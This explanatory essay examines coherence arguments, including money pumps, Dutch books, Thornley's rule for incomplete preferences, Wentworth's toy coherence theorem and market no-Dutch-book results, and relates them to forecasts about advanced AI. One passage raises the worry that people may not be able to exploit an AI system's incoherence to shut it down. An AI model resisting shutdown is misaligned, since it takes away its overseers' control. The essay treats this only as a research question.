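Some AI-safety researchers treat coherence as relative in the same way. If a person can't find a way to extract resources from a system, the system is at least as coherent as that person can detect, even if a cleverer counterparty could exploit it. By this measure, an AI system could be coherent relative to every human it deals with but not relative to a faster AI system.

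One participant in an online debate about the forecast asked who would money-pump a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Most money pumps and Dutch books look contrived and seem unlikely to occur unless an adversary arranges them. The participant suggested that financial markets might put some pressure on the system to be consistent, as might negotiations with people while it was still gaining power. But the system could learn to avoid losses in those settings without changing its other preferences, just as a careful bond trader can have circular preferences about pizza.

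Another participant replied that the usual prediction is only that AI systems will be coherent enough in practice that people can't, for example, rely on their incoherence to shut them down, which is weaker than predicting perfect coherence.

That worry is reasonable, but money pumps do little to support it. If people can't find a system's inconsistencies, they can't exploit them, so their offers give the system no reason to remove them, and it may keep a great many. The prediction then depends on the system being better at planning and reasoning than the people who want to stop it.

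### When the agent sees the offers coming

The agents in the previous section mostly decided on each offer separately, as it came. Rabinowicz argues that if an agent is competent at logic and mathematics and prefers being better off, others can exploit it only if it decides this way. He calls an agent that decides on the offers together *unified*.

A unified agent that can buy the two rain tickets compares four packages:

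| Package | Result if it rains | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rain ticket, at 52 cents | +48 cents | −52 cents |
| Only the other ticket, at 50 cents | −50 cents | +50 cents |
| Both tickets | −2 cents | −2 cents |

It won't buy both, because buying neither is better whatever the weather. It might still buy one, and its probabilities are as incoherent as before.

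The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested that an agent open to a Dutch book must be logically confused, since it values the same set of bets differently as a package than as separate tickets. Rabinowicz disagrees, arguing that the value of a package can differ from the sum of its parts without a logical mistake. He gives the example of someone who would pick a knife over a fork but may still gain more from adding a fork to the knife than from adding a second knife.

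When offers come one after another, knowing about them in advance may sometimes be enough to protect the agent. Suppose the diner prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The diner holds a mushroom slice, and the host will offer pineapple, then onion, then mushroom, charging a penny a swap and stopping as soon as the diner refuses.

A diner who plans ahead reasons backwards from the last offer. If they held onion, they would pay to swap it for mushroom and end up three pennies poorer. They like that less than having pineapple for one penny, so they would refuse to swap pineapple for onion. They therefore expect the first swap to leave them with pineapple for one penny, which they prefer to the mushroom they started with. They accept that swap and stop, having paid one penny for a slice they wanted.

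But suppose the host is persistent and repeats any offer that the diner refuses. There are three rounds, whatever the diner does. Rabinowicz shows that planning ahead no longer helps. The next table gives the diner's reasoning, starting with the last round.

| Round | Swaps so far | Final result if they swap now | Final result if they refuse now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Pineapple, −1 cent | Mushroom |
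| 3 | 1 | Onion, −2 cents | Pineapple, −1 cent |
| 3 | 2 | Mushroom, −3 cents | Onion, −2 cents |
| 2 | 0 | Onion, −2 cents | Pineapple, −1 cent |
| 2 | 1 | Mushroom, −3 cents | Onion, −2 cents |
| 1 | 0 | Mushroom, −3 cents | Onion, −2 cents |

In every row, the diner prefers the result of swapping. They swap three times and end up with the mushroom slice they started with, three cents poorer, as they knew from the beginning they would. Rabinowicz has proved that the same thing happens with any number of options and laps, as long as the fees stay too small to change the diner's preferences.

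Here the host must also come back even after a refusal, and the diner must believe that they will. If the diner thought that refusing once would end the offers, they would pay for pineapple and stop.

Persistence also defeats planning when an agent expects its own beliefs to go wrong. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that by tomorrow it will have become too pessimistic about some claim, and will give it a probability of one half. It thinks that the claim would really have a probability of three quarters in that case. Rabinowicz describes three bets that the agent will find fair at the time, using an example from the philosopher David Christensen:

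- Today, the agent pays $1 for a ticket that pays $5 if it becomes pessimistic.
- Today, it also pays $15 for a ticket that pays $20 if the claim is true. It gets its $15 back if it doesn't become pessimistic.
- Tomorrow, if it has become pessimistic, it sells the second ticket back for $10.

If the agent doesn't become pessimistic, it loses the $1 it paid for the first ticket. If it does, it makes $4 on the first ticket and loses $5 on the second, so it still loses $1.

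An agent that knew all this could refuse today's bets, hoping the bookmaker would go away. Skyrms's answer was a bookmaker who makes tomorrow's offer regardless and adds a small bonus to every bet. With a bonus of 10 cents, accepting each of today's bets leaves the agent 10 cents better off than refusing it, whatever the agent does tomorrow. So it accepts and ends up losing 70 or 80 cents, even though its original worry about its future judgement may have been sensible.

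A unified agent would refuse all three bets as a package, and the unified diner would never choose to end up with mushroom and three cents poorer. To protect itself this way, an agent needs to know which offers are coming and compare many combinations of them. Twenty offers that it can accept or refuse make 1,048,576 packages. The agent also has to stick to its plan even if it later prefers to do something else. Rabinowicz thinks that people can usually make a single decision about offers that come at the same time, but that deciding separately on offers spread over time is "a fact of life".

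Circular preferences also don't determine which plan the diner should choose, because for each of the three slices there is another they like better. Rabinowicz allows that the diner may still be able to choose sensibly from all three at once, and he calls such a cycle *benign*. If no choice from the whole set makes sense, the cycle is *vicious*, and an agent can't escape the pump by planning because it has no way to settle on a plan.

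Isaac Levi, another philosopher, denied that losing to a persistent exploiter is irrational. He argued that the diner can't decide at the first offer what they will do at the third, so refusing everything is never one of their options, and they never choose something worse than an option they have. In Levi's view, the host is "taxing" them for their preferences, and changing one's preferences to avoid a tax isn't always a good idea. Rabinowicz accepts that the diner in his example can't settle the later choices at the start, so he changes the example. The diner could now plan all three answers in advance but still decides on each offer as it comes. Refusing everything is then an option the diner has but doesn't consider, just as it is for someone who judges the two rain tickets separately. Rabinowicz also agrees with Levi that avoiding the tax whatever the sacrifice would be unreasonable.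 It is worth avoiding only if *n* × *l* exceeds *c*.

### Remembering what it turned down

Agents with incomplete preferences have a much simpler defence. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that such an agent should never choose anything it likes less than something it has already turned down.

The agent with an apple and a penny can't rank the pair, or the apple alone, against an orange. It swaps the pair for the orange, and so turns the pair down. Then somebody offers it the apple for the orange. The rule requires it to refuse, because it likes the apple less than the pair it turned down. It keeps the orange, which it doesn't consider worse than the pair. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences either, because it has no preference between the orange and the apple.

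The rule never makes an agent refuse something it prefers to what it holds, as long as the agent can always keep what it has and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent holds an orange and prefers a mango to it, but the rule forbids the mango because the agent once turned down a peach, which it prefers to the mango. By transitivity, it also prefers the peach to the orange. So it would never have refused the peach while holding the orange, or traded the peach for the orange. And if it had turned down the peach before getting the orange, the rule would have stopped it from taking the orange. The situation therefore can't come about.

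So no series of swaps, however long, can take such an agent from one option to another that it likes less. The agent can have any number of gaps in its preferences and doesn't need to know what offers are coming, as long as it remembers what it has turned down. Thornley gives a proof that also covers agents that can't always keep what they have. These agents do need to know the offers in advance and reason backwards from the last one, as the diner did. Otherwise they might give up a good option and find that only worse ones remain.

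Thornley suggests that advanced AI systems could follow the rule better than people can because they could be better at remembering their past decisions. Whether they do depends on how people use them. If two copies of a system trade for the same owner, one can swap the apple and a penny for the orange, and the other can swap the orange for the apple. The owner then loses a penny even though neither copy broke the rule. The same thing can happen with a single copy that starts each session with no record of the last.

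Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. The apple and the penny are gone, so it shouldn't matter that the agent turned them down. Thornley replies that a forecast about AI must instead assume that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up, which he finds implausible. His reply seems right, since an agent has an obvious reason to take account of its past choices if doing so saves it money.

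Some readers wondered whether an agent that follows the rule ends up with complete preferences. Once it has turned down the apple and the penny in favor of the orange, it will act as if it preferred the orange to an apple alone. Thornley agrees that its preferences would eventually become complete in this sense, but only after it had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

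He also explains how an observer could detect a gap. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, and later accepts B in exchange for A. It must be either indifferent between them or unable to rank them. The observer then offers to trade A plus a dollar for the agent's B. An indifferent agent will accept, so one that refuses must have a gap in its preferences.

Yudkowsky objected that he could complete the money pump himself. Whenever the agent couldn't rank two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him, and he didn't expect the agent to mind. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would refuse the swap that completed the pump. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which is immune to money pumps only because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't look like an expected utility maximiser,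 and doesn't lose out.

Thornley replied that the rock is a bad comparison, because one can describe it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but can't rank either against B. Another participant thought such an agent was barely different from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed about an agent with a single gap in its preferences, but said one with many gaps could behave very differently.

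He is right that offers alone can't force the agent to fill in the gaps in its preferences. Yudkowsky is also asking whether anything very capable will have many gaps in the first place. Neither of them settled that question, and money-pump arguments can't settle it.

Even with memory, the agent can miss a gain. Suppose it holds an apple. Someone will offer it an orange for the apple and, if it accepts, will then offer an apple and a penny for the orange. The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed that agents with incomplete preferences should swap only for something they strictly prefer. As Thornley notes, an agent that does this will refuse the orange and miss the penny. Thornley's own rule doesn't forbid that refusal either. To be sure of getting the penny, the agent has to know about the second offer before it answers the first. This loss is waste, because nobody gains from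 it.

The rule also depends on strict preferences being transitive. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but be unable to rank A against C. Given a choice between A and C, it may take C. It will then want to pay a penny to move to B, and another to move to A, which it could have had for free. The rule would prevent this only by making the agent refuse B, which it prefers to C.

Thornley pointed out that an agent that knows the offers in advance will simply take A at the start. But he had become less sure that it was reasonable to assume such knowledge when predicting what advanced AI systems will do. This knowledge also makes the agent behave oddly. It would pay a penny to get A without being offered the later trades, because it expects that choosing C would leave it with A and two pennies poorer. Another participant thought that paying to avoid more options was close enough to a loss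 to count as one.

With circular preferences, the rule can forbid every option. After the diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, the rule forbids taking the onion, because they have turned down a free mushroom slice that they like better. Once they refuse the onion, the rule also forbids keeping the pineapple, because they prefer onion. It forbids going back to mushroom too, because that would leave them a penny poorer than if they had never swapped. The diner needs either a plan they can stick to or different preferences.

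An agent can avoid Dutch books by keeping a record of all its bets. If it already holds the rain ticket, it can see that buying the other ticket would guarantee a loss of 2 cents, and refuse. The second ticket still looks fair by the agent's probabilities, so the agent has to go by its record instead. Similarly, in a ten-horse race, it can buy nine tickets and refuse the tenth.

When the bets are about many connected events, keeping such an account can be as hard as finding the Dutch book. The agent does have an advantage, because it needs to find only one possible outcome in which its tickets pay at least what they cost, and it can check that outcome by adding up the payouts. A counterparty who wants a guaranteed profit has to rule out every such outcome.

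## Losses with no counterparty

Almost every loss in the previous section needed somebody to cause it, such as a bookmaker to sell the second ticket or a host to keep offering slices. Defenders of the forecast about AI reply that an agent spending a limited resource inconsistently gets less for it than it could have, even if nobody is trying to take advantage of the agent.

### A hospital budget

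Yudkowsky works through a case of this kind in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, with the hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. He took the administrator, Robert, from an experiment published in 2000. Most of its subjects got angry at Robert for even weighing a five-year-old's $1 million liver transplant against other uses of the money. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

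| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| Buy a dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| Buy a liver for the child | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert buys the liver and turns down the other two options. If he put a consistent price on a life, buying the liver would mean the price was at least $1 million, and turning down the dialysis machine would mean it was at most $33,333. The other two options together cost $110,000 and save 103 people, so switching to them would save 102 more people and leave $890,000 to spend.

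The same reasoning applies to a longer list. If no single price fits Robert's choices, he must have accepted an option that costs more per life than one he rejected. Moving money from the accepted option to the rejected one would save more people. So if Robert is already saving as many people as he can, some price fits. More than one price may fit. For example, if he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no options in between, both $510,000 and $590,000 fit.

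Yudkowsky adds that this works only for options that are small compared with the budget. Robert has to turn down an option that saves 100,000 people for $200 million, although that is only $2,000 a life. He may also have $4 million left when the next-best option costs $5 million and saves 15 people. He would then spend the $4 million on an option that saves 8. At the larger option's rate, $4 million would save 12 people, so he saves at most four fewer lives than the best possible use of his budget would.

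The seller of the liver receives $1 million, but nobody receives the 102 lives. The seller also doesn't need to know what Robert wants or make him more than one offer.

This loss depends on Robert being able to move money between the two purchases. Suppose instead that he gets monthly grants, which he has to spend within the month. In March he gets $100,000 and can buy either the dialysis machine or a vaccination campaign that saves five people. In September he gets $1 million, and the only option is the liver. He chooses the campaign and the liver. He has now refused to save three lives at $33,333 each and paid $1 million to save another, so no single price per life fits his choices. But he has saved six people, the most he could have saved with those grants. If he could keep September's grant until the next March, and the dialysis machine was still for sale, buying the liver would mean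 saving at least two fewer people.

The environment therefore has to provide at least two uses of the same resource that serve the same end. These uses have to be available at the same time unless the agent can save the resource for later.

If Robert has two goals, saving children and saving old people, a single choice can't show that he is wasting money. Yudkowsky allows that he might value a ten-year-old's life as much as five grandparents' lives. He would then be right to move $100,000 from saving 8 old people to saving 2 children, even though this saves 6 fewer people. But if he also twice moves money from saving 1 child to saving 2 old people, he gives up the 2 children and gets back only 4 of the 8 old people, so the other 4 die without any more children being saved.

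In a similar example from Yudkowsky, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Other people have the three missing apples, so her loss is exploitation, even if each of them made only one trade and never heard about the rest. Robert's loss of four lives is waste because nobody gained them.

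The waste depends on how inconsistent Robert's prices are, and small inconsistencies waste very little. Suppose two departments of the hospital each have $10 million of options in every $100,000 range of cost per life saved, spread evenly. One department accepts options up to $600,000 a life, and the other only up to $400,000. If both switched to $500,000, the first would drop $10 million of options that save 18 people, and the second would add $10 million of options that save 22, so the hospital would save 4 more people for the same money. If the limits had been $550,000 and $450,000, the switch would save only 1 more.

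Halving the gap cuts the loss to a quarter, because there is less money to move and each dollar does less good by moving. In a Dutch book, by contrast, the certain loss only halves if the prices of two tickets add up to $1.01 instead of $1.02. In *n* × *l* > *c*, a small inconsistency in a budget makes *l* very small, but *c* can also be small, since Robert only has to sort his options by cost per life and work down the list.

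### Bacteria and budgets

John Wentworth thinks that situations like Robert's are normal. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, he summarised the main coherence theorems as showing that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or throws away resources. The theorems assume that resources such as money or energy exist, and the system's other preferences can be inferred from how it spends them. If it uses up resources to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y.

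Rohin Shah, whose objection was that any behaviour maximises some utility function, had a narrower target than this. He was criticising people who argued that an AI system would be dangerous just from the fact that it was intelligent. He agreed that the theorems do say something about how a system will act if one makes three assumptions:

- There are resources.
- The system has no preferences about how it uses them.
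- It does have preferences about other things that the resources can affect.

Wentworth asked how narrow a setting Shah had in mind, since "limited resources are everywhere". Even *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, needs to use them efficiently. Wentworth expected the theorems to make substantive predictions about a bacterium swimming in search of food. Even false predictions would teach biologists something about the bacterium or how it evolved.

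Shah replied that for a particular system, the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious, and the theorems then have content. "It's the abstract argument that feels flawed to me", he wrote. Wentworth called this a fair answer and thought they basically agreed, but he also thought many of Shah's readers had come to believe the theorems are harder to apply than they are.

Shah's second assumption is the most likely to fail. If Robert had promised the liver to the child's parents and cared about keeping his word, buying the liver might not be a waste. An observer can't tell whether a system is wasting something without knowing what it wants.

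Waste is easier to identify when the resources belong to somebody else. A company that uses an AI agent to write software cares about its computing bill and the quality of the software, so it can tell when the agent spends an hour on one bug that it should have spent on another. The company then has a reason to fix how the agent uses computing time, but it may have no reason to change the agent's other preferences, and it can't infer from the waste what those preferences are.

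In another discussion, Wentworth said that inefficiency can't always be exploited in practice, and gave *E. coli* as an example. A bacterium can't sign contracts or choose between arbitrary trades, and the energy it wastes probably ends up as heat. To get that energy, another agent would have to do something like restructure the bacterium's metabolism, which is nothing like trading with it. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell therefore usually think of coherence in terms of *Pareto optimality*. A system is Pareto optimal if it can't get more of one thing it wants without getting less of another.

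The other participant replied that rivals may still punish the waste. Bacteria that waste less energy can leave more descendants, so a wasteful design can disappear over the generations even if no individual bacterium changes. The participant admitted that this felt like an attempt to rescue the idea that exploitation is fundamental. The reply fairly describes how waste can matter without trade, but rivals can have this effect just by eating the same food, without knowing about the inconsistency or doing anything to trigger it.

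### A theorem without trades

Wentworth and Lorell also have a proof that doesn't mention trades, money or adversaries, which Wentworth published in August 2024 as *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. It makes three assumptions about the agent and its world:

- At each step, the agent sees the complete state of the world and chooses an action.
- The current state and the action determine the next state, so nothing happens by chance.
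- Only the state at the end has any value.

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state at each step. The theorem shows that some policies aren't the best way to achieve any goal except the trivial one, which values all final states equally. These are exactly the policies whose choices contradict each other in a way that connects all the final states.

Suppose a robot is in a building with a kitchen, a hall and a workshop. Every hour, it can go to any room or stay where it is, and only its location at midnight matters. Its policy is always to stay put.

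At 11 p.m. the robot stays in whichever room it is in, although it could move to another. Staying in the kitchen is best only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the workshop, and staying in the workshop is best only if the reverse is true. The same argument applies to the hall, so the policy is best only if all three rooms have the same value. If the workshop is worth $50 more than the kitchen, a robot that starts in the kitchen loses $50 by staying there.

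A contradiction can also come earlier. Suppose that in a larger building, the robot can get to either the east wing or the west wing from both the front door and the side door. From the front door it goes through the east wing to the library, and from the side door it goes through the west wing to the studio. If its policy is the best one, the library must be the best room it can reach through the east wing, and the studio the best through the west wing. Since it could have reached either room from either door, its choice at the front door implies that the library is at least as good as the studio, and its choice at the side door implies the reverse, so the two rooms must have the same value.

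These equalities can form a chain. If other choices show that the studio and the attic have the same value, then so do the library and the attic. If the chain includes every final room, only the trivial goal is left. Otherwise, we can group the rooms that must have equal value and rank the groups by the robot's choices. The ranking can't run in a circle, because the groups in the circle would then be equal too. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a goal for which the robot's policy is best. This proves the other half of the theorem.

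The standard is easy to meet. In the three-room building, the robot can go to any of three rooms from each of three rooms, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies for the last hour. Only the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 policies that lead to a different room from each starting point fail the test. These include staying put, and always moving from the kitchen to the hall, from the hall to the workshop and from the workshop to the kitchen. Each of the other 21 policies leaves out at least one room, so it is best for a goal such as being anywhere but that room. With ten rooms, only about one in 2,756 policies for the last hour would fail.

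Only the last hour matters in this building, because the robot can reach any room from any other. It could move in circles all day, go to the best room at 11 p.m., and still be following the best policy. The electricity it used counts as wasted only if the final state includes the robot's battery charge and we assume that more charge is better. Shah asked for this kind of assumption about resources.

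In some cases the theorem rules out no policy. If the robot can reach only one room by midnight, it has no choice that could contradict another, and every policy is best for every goal. If it can reach several rooms but all are equally valuable, every policy is again best, and an inconsistent robot loses nothing. One commenter pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that if the robot always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same state, then whatever it does is the best way to get wherever it ends up.

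This case matters because one can always describe the world so that no two routes reach the same state. Another commenter described an agent that can enter a building by two doors and picks a different prize room depending on which door it used. If the final state is only which prize room the agent is in, both choices can be right only if the prizes are equally valuable. But if the agent gets a bonus for walking straight ahead, both choices can be right even if the prizes differ in value. Wentworth accepted this too. He thinks the theorem has content only over periods when nothing the agent directly cares about happens, such as while it carries out a long plan.

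The robot that stays put might also be unable to rank the rooms. Wentworth treats an agent's preferences as whatever its choices reveal, so the theorem doesn't distinguish this robot from one whose preferences contradict each other. But a robot that can't rank the rooms hasn't ended up in one it likes less than an alternative. The theorem shows only that no goal that ranks the rooms can explain its behavior.

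The theorem also doesn't cover uncertainty about the current state, which Wentworth says would break the proof, so it can't show that an agent needs consistent probabilities.

### What waste adds

Inconsistent agents can lose in many more situations once waste is counted. Most agents divide money, time or computing power between tasks many times a day, and any of these divisions can be inconsistent. No one has to offer them exploitative trades or bets. The number of situations, *n*, can therefore be very large, although the loss in each, *l*, may be tiny.

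Inconsistent probabilities can also cause waste without any bets. Consider the statistician whom Schervish and colleagues describe, who always uses a test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0. Suppose the statistician has 300 measurements from a precise instrument for every 400 from a noisy one, and uses a 10% test for the precise instrument and a 1% test for the noisy one instead:

| | Change in mistakes with the precise instrument | Change in mistakes with the noisy instrument | Total |
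|---|---|---|---|
| If the answer is always 0 | +15 | −16 | −1 |
| If the answer is always 1 | −39 | +37 | −2 |

The new tests make fewer mistakes of both kinds. As long as the answer is 0 equally often for the two instruments, the new tests are better no matter how often that is. The statistician lost accuracy by using the same test everywhere, even though no bookmaker could have profited from it. The improvement is small, at one or two fewer mistakes in 700 measurements.

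However, circular preferences cause waste only where the agent can move around the circle by itself. Someone whose preferences among three cities run in a circle can lose money on their own, because they can always drive to the next city and must pay for petrol each time. The diner can't lose money this way in a restaurant that doesn't swap slices.

People who make the choices in the Allais paradox often waste nothing. Suppose someone takes a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million on Monday, and a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million on Tuesday. Each of the other three combinations of choices would leave them worse off for some outcomes of the draws. Choosing the opposite both times, for example, would have given them a 5% chance of getting nothing, whereas their own choices guarantee them at least $1 million. They lose for certain only if somebody sets up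 a sequence like Yudkowsky's with the switch.

A system can avoid waste entirely and still not be an expected utility maximiser. Wentworth's example is an idealised financial market. Suppose Ann mostly wants apples, Ben mostly wants pears, and they trade until neither can gain without the other losing. If Ann becomes richer, the price of apples in pears will rise, even though neither person's tastes have changed. No fruit is wasted, but an observer who treated the market as a single agent would see its preferences shift for no apparent reason.

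## What competitive markets do to inconsistent traders

An agent that trades in a market gets many more offers than a diner gets from a single host. Economists have used this to argue that inconsistent traders can't matter much. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes two versions of the argument. In one, money pumps bankrupt these traders, so they play no important part in the economy. In the other, people rarely make trades that impoverish them, so few people can have preferences that would lead to such trades. Both versions assume that somebody in the market would exploit an inconsistent trader, but that often doesn't happen where sellers compete.

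### One price for everybody

Laibson gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so values an apple at $10 million. In a competitive market they pay the same price as everyone else, and the mistake costs them nothing. If they believe that only apples from one particular farm will save them, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge them up to $10 million.

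Competition also limits what an agent loses through circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and would pay up to $1 for each swap. A lone dealer who holds all three goods can charge $1 each time and collect $3 by the time the agent is back at A. In a competitive market where A costs $10.00, B $10.40 and C $10.90, the agent pays 40 cents to move from A to B and 50 cents to move from B to C, then gets 90 cents back when it moves from C to A. The price differences on a round trip always add up to zero, so the agent loses only the fees, which total 3 cents if a broker charges 1 cent a swap.

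Competition makes *l*, the loss per offer, much smaller, but a market is always open, which can make *n* much larger. An agent that completed a lap every minute would lose $43.20 a day in fees. The lone dealer would have to lead it through more than 14 laps a day to take as much. The brokers who collect the fees don't need to know anything about the agent's preferences.

### The no-Dutch-book theorem

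Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general result of this kind. The consumers in their model have preferences that can change over time, like someone who wants to start a diet tomorrow but, when tomorrow comes, wants to start it the day after. They use the term "Dutch book" for any series of trades that leaves a consumer with strictly less than she started with, so it includes money pumps.

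Laibson gives an example with three days, which is easiest to follow with loaves of bread. A consumer owns 3 loaves for day one, 2 for day two and 1 for day three. Her preferences on the first two days are:

Day one: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Day two: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the numbers of loaves she eats on days one, two and three. On day one, she cares equally about days two and three. On day two, she cares twice as much about day two as about day three. She is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee this change.

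| | Loaves for days 1, 2, 3 if she deals with a lone trader | Loaves for days 1, 2, 3 in a competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The lone trader makes each offer just good enough for her to accept. She ends up with less bread on every day, and the trader gains about a third of a loaf. In the market, a loaf for one day costs the same as a loaf for another. She swaps half a day-two loaf for half a day-three loaf, then changes her mind and swaps back.

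The theorem makes several assumptions, which Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out:

- Consumers know the current and future prices, and the price of bread for day three is the same whether they buy it on day one or day two.
- Preferences are *time-separable*. The value of a loaf on one day doesn't depend on how much the consumer eats on other days.
- More bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less than the one before.

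Consumers may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, however wrong. The argument then has three steps:

1. At market prices, a consumer can only exchange one bundle for another of equal value, so trading by itself never makes her poorer.
2. She never throws anything away. With time-separable preferences, any extra wealth that she passes on to the next day will make her eat more on each of the remaining days, which she always welcomes.
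3. What she finally eats is therefore worth exactly as much as what she owned at the start. If she had less on some day and no more on any other, it would be worth less. So no Dutch book can occur.

The second step can fail if preferences aren't time-separable, and Selden and Wei describe a counterexample by Laibson and Yariv. On day one, the consumer cares only about how much she will eat on day three. On day two, she will maximise ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on each day and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, bread is measured in crates, and a crate costs the same for each day. If she reaches day two with 0.8 crates, she will eat 0.6 and leave 0.2 for day three. If she reaches it with 0.5 crates, she will leave all 0.5 for day three. So if she owns 0.8 crates on day one and foresees this, she does best to get rid of 0.3 of them. Eating the 0.3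 on day one wouldn't help, because she would then eat the other 0.5 on day two.

The theorem also applies only to markets in equilibrium, where supply equals demand. Gabrieli and Ghosal showed that when preferences change over time, there may be no prices at which supply equals demand while everybody buys what they want and foresees future prices correctly.

Laibson shows that even a lone trader can't profitably sell the consumer anything if she foresees on day one what she will want on day two, and she keeps her 3, 2 and 1 loaves. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, has a similar result for markets with transaction costs, where Dutch books are plausible only if people have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each trade in the example carries a fee of a hundredth of a loaf, the naive consumer ends up two hundredths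 of a loaf poorer. If she knew she would reverse the first trade, she wouldn't make it.

Foresight may not help the diner whose circular preferences about pizza are inconsistent at a single moment. Rabinowicz's persistent host repeats every offer the diner refuses, and so defeats even a diner who plans ahead. A market that stays open has the same effect without anyone intending it, because the agent can always make the swap it has just turned down. The diner would lose only the fees, but could lose them knowingly.

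### What the theorem leaves out

A consumer can avoid every Dutch book and still be worse off for having traded. In another of Laibson's examples, she has the same preferences but starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 loaves for days one, two and three, and trades in a competitive market to reach 3, 2 and 1. She still has six loaves, so nobody has taken anything from her. But the result is worse by both her day-one preferences (1.45 instead of 1.47) and her day-two preferences, and on day three she has half a loaf less. This waste happens even if she foresees everything, because on day two she can't resist eating some of the bread meant for day three.

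She could avoid the loss by signing a contract on day one that fixes what she will eat, but Laibson lists some obstacles. The contract would have to allow for all kinds of unexpected events, and it would work only if no third party were willing to help her undo it. She would also have to be fairly sure she wasn't making a mistake, because she couldn't reverse the contract.

Trade can also hide inconsistent preferences. Someone who saw only that the naive consumer ate 3, 2 and 1 loaves might conclude that she had always given day one a weight of 1, day two a weight of ⅔ and day three a weight of ⅓. Selden and Wei show that when a consumer has logarithmic preferences like hers, one unchanging set of preferences explains what she eats at any prices. They call such a consumer *effectively consistent*. Yariv and Laibson found more generally that, under mild conditions, a standard model with consistent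 preferences can explain any pattern of demand, but will then be bad at predicting what people do in other markets.

This weakens both versions of the argument that Laibson describes. If competition prevents Dutch books, inconsistent people needn't go bankrupt, and the rarity of Dutch books isn't evidence that inconsistent people are rare. Similarly, an AI system could look coherent in its market trades while its preferences are still inconsistent.

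### Profits that survive competition

Competition can pass all of lenders' profits on to a borrower and still leave her with a bad loan. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, describes a loan with two repayments due a month apart. The borrower will be more impatient when the first is due than when she takes out the loan, and she underestimates this.

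The next table works through one case of their model. Repaying *x* thousand dollars in one month feels as bad to the borrower as losing *x*²/2 thousand dollars of spending. When the first repayment is due, she will give the second only half its proper weight. Lenders charge no interest and compete until they make no profit.

| | Borrows | First repayment | Second repayment | Value of the loan to her when she signs |
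|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower who foresees her impatience | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Borrower who doesn't: what she expects | $3,000 | $1,732 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Borrower who doesn't: what happens | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 |

The contract in the last two rows lets the borrower choose her repayments when the first is due. By then, she will find paying $1,732 at once exactly as bad as paying $1,000 now and $2,000 later, so a tiny incentive will make her delay. When she signs, she thinks she will be a little more patient than that, so she expects to pay only the $1,732. The loan therefore looks cheap and she borrows too much, even though the lender gets back only what it lent.

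The size of a borrower's error hardly matters, because someone who misjudges her future impatience very slightly gets the same contract as someone who misjudges it badly. By contrast, slight inconsistencies in Robert's hospital budget cause very few deaths. Heidhues and colleagues propose requiring lenders to charge a single interest rate for delay, so that a small error about future impatience would lead to only a small error about the cost.

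Firms can also profit from prices that customers don't think about. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, by Gabaix and Laibson, gives the example of a Hilton hotel room that costs $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, but end up spending $20 on them. The extras cost Hilton nothing, so competition drives the price of the room down to $80.

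A rival called Transparent could advertise $100 rooms with free extras and warn people about the price of extras at Hilton. But guests who heeded the warning would do better to stay at Hilton and avoid the extras, for example by bringing their own phone. If they value the inconvenience at $10, the stay costs them $90 in all. The campaign would bring Transparent no customers, so it has no reason to run one.

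Suppose now that three quarters of the guests ignore the extras. Hilton then has to charge $85 for a room to break even. For every 100 guests:

- The 75 who ignore the extras pay $105 each, or $5 more than a room costs to provide. They lose $375 in total.
- The 25 who avoid the extras pay $85 and put up with $10 of inconvenience. They are $5 better off each, or $125 in total.
- The remaining $250 is the inconvenience of avoiding the extras, which benefits nobody.

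In this example, Transparent can win the better-informed guests only if fewer than half of all guests ignore the extras. Hilton would then charge more than $90 for a room, and avoiding the extras would bring a guest's total above $100.

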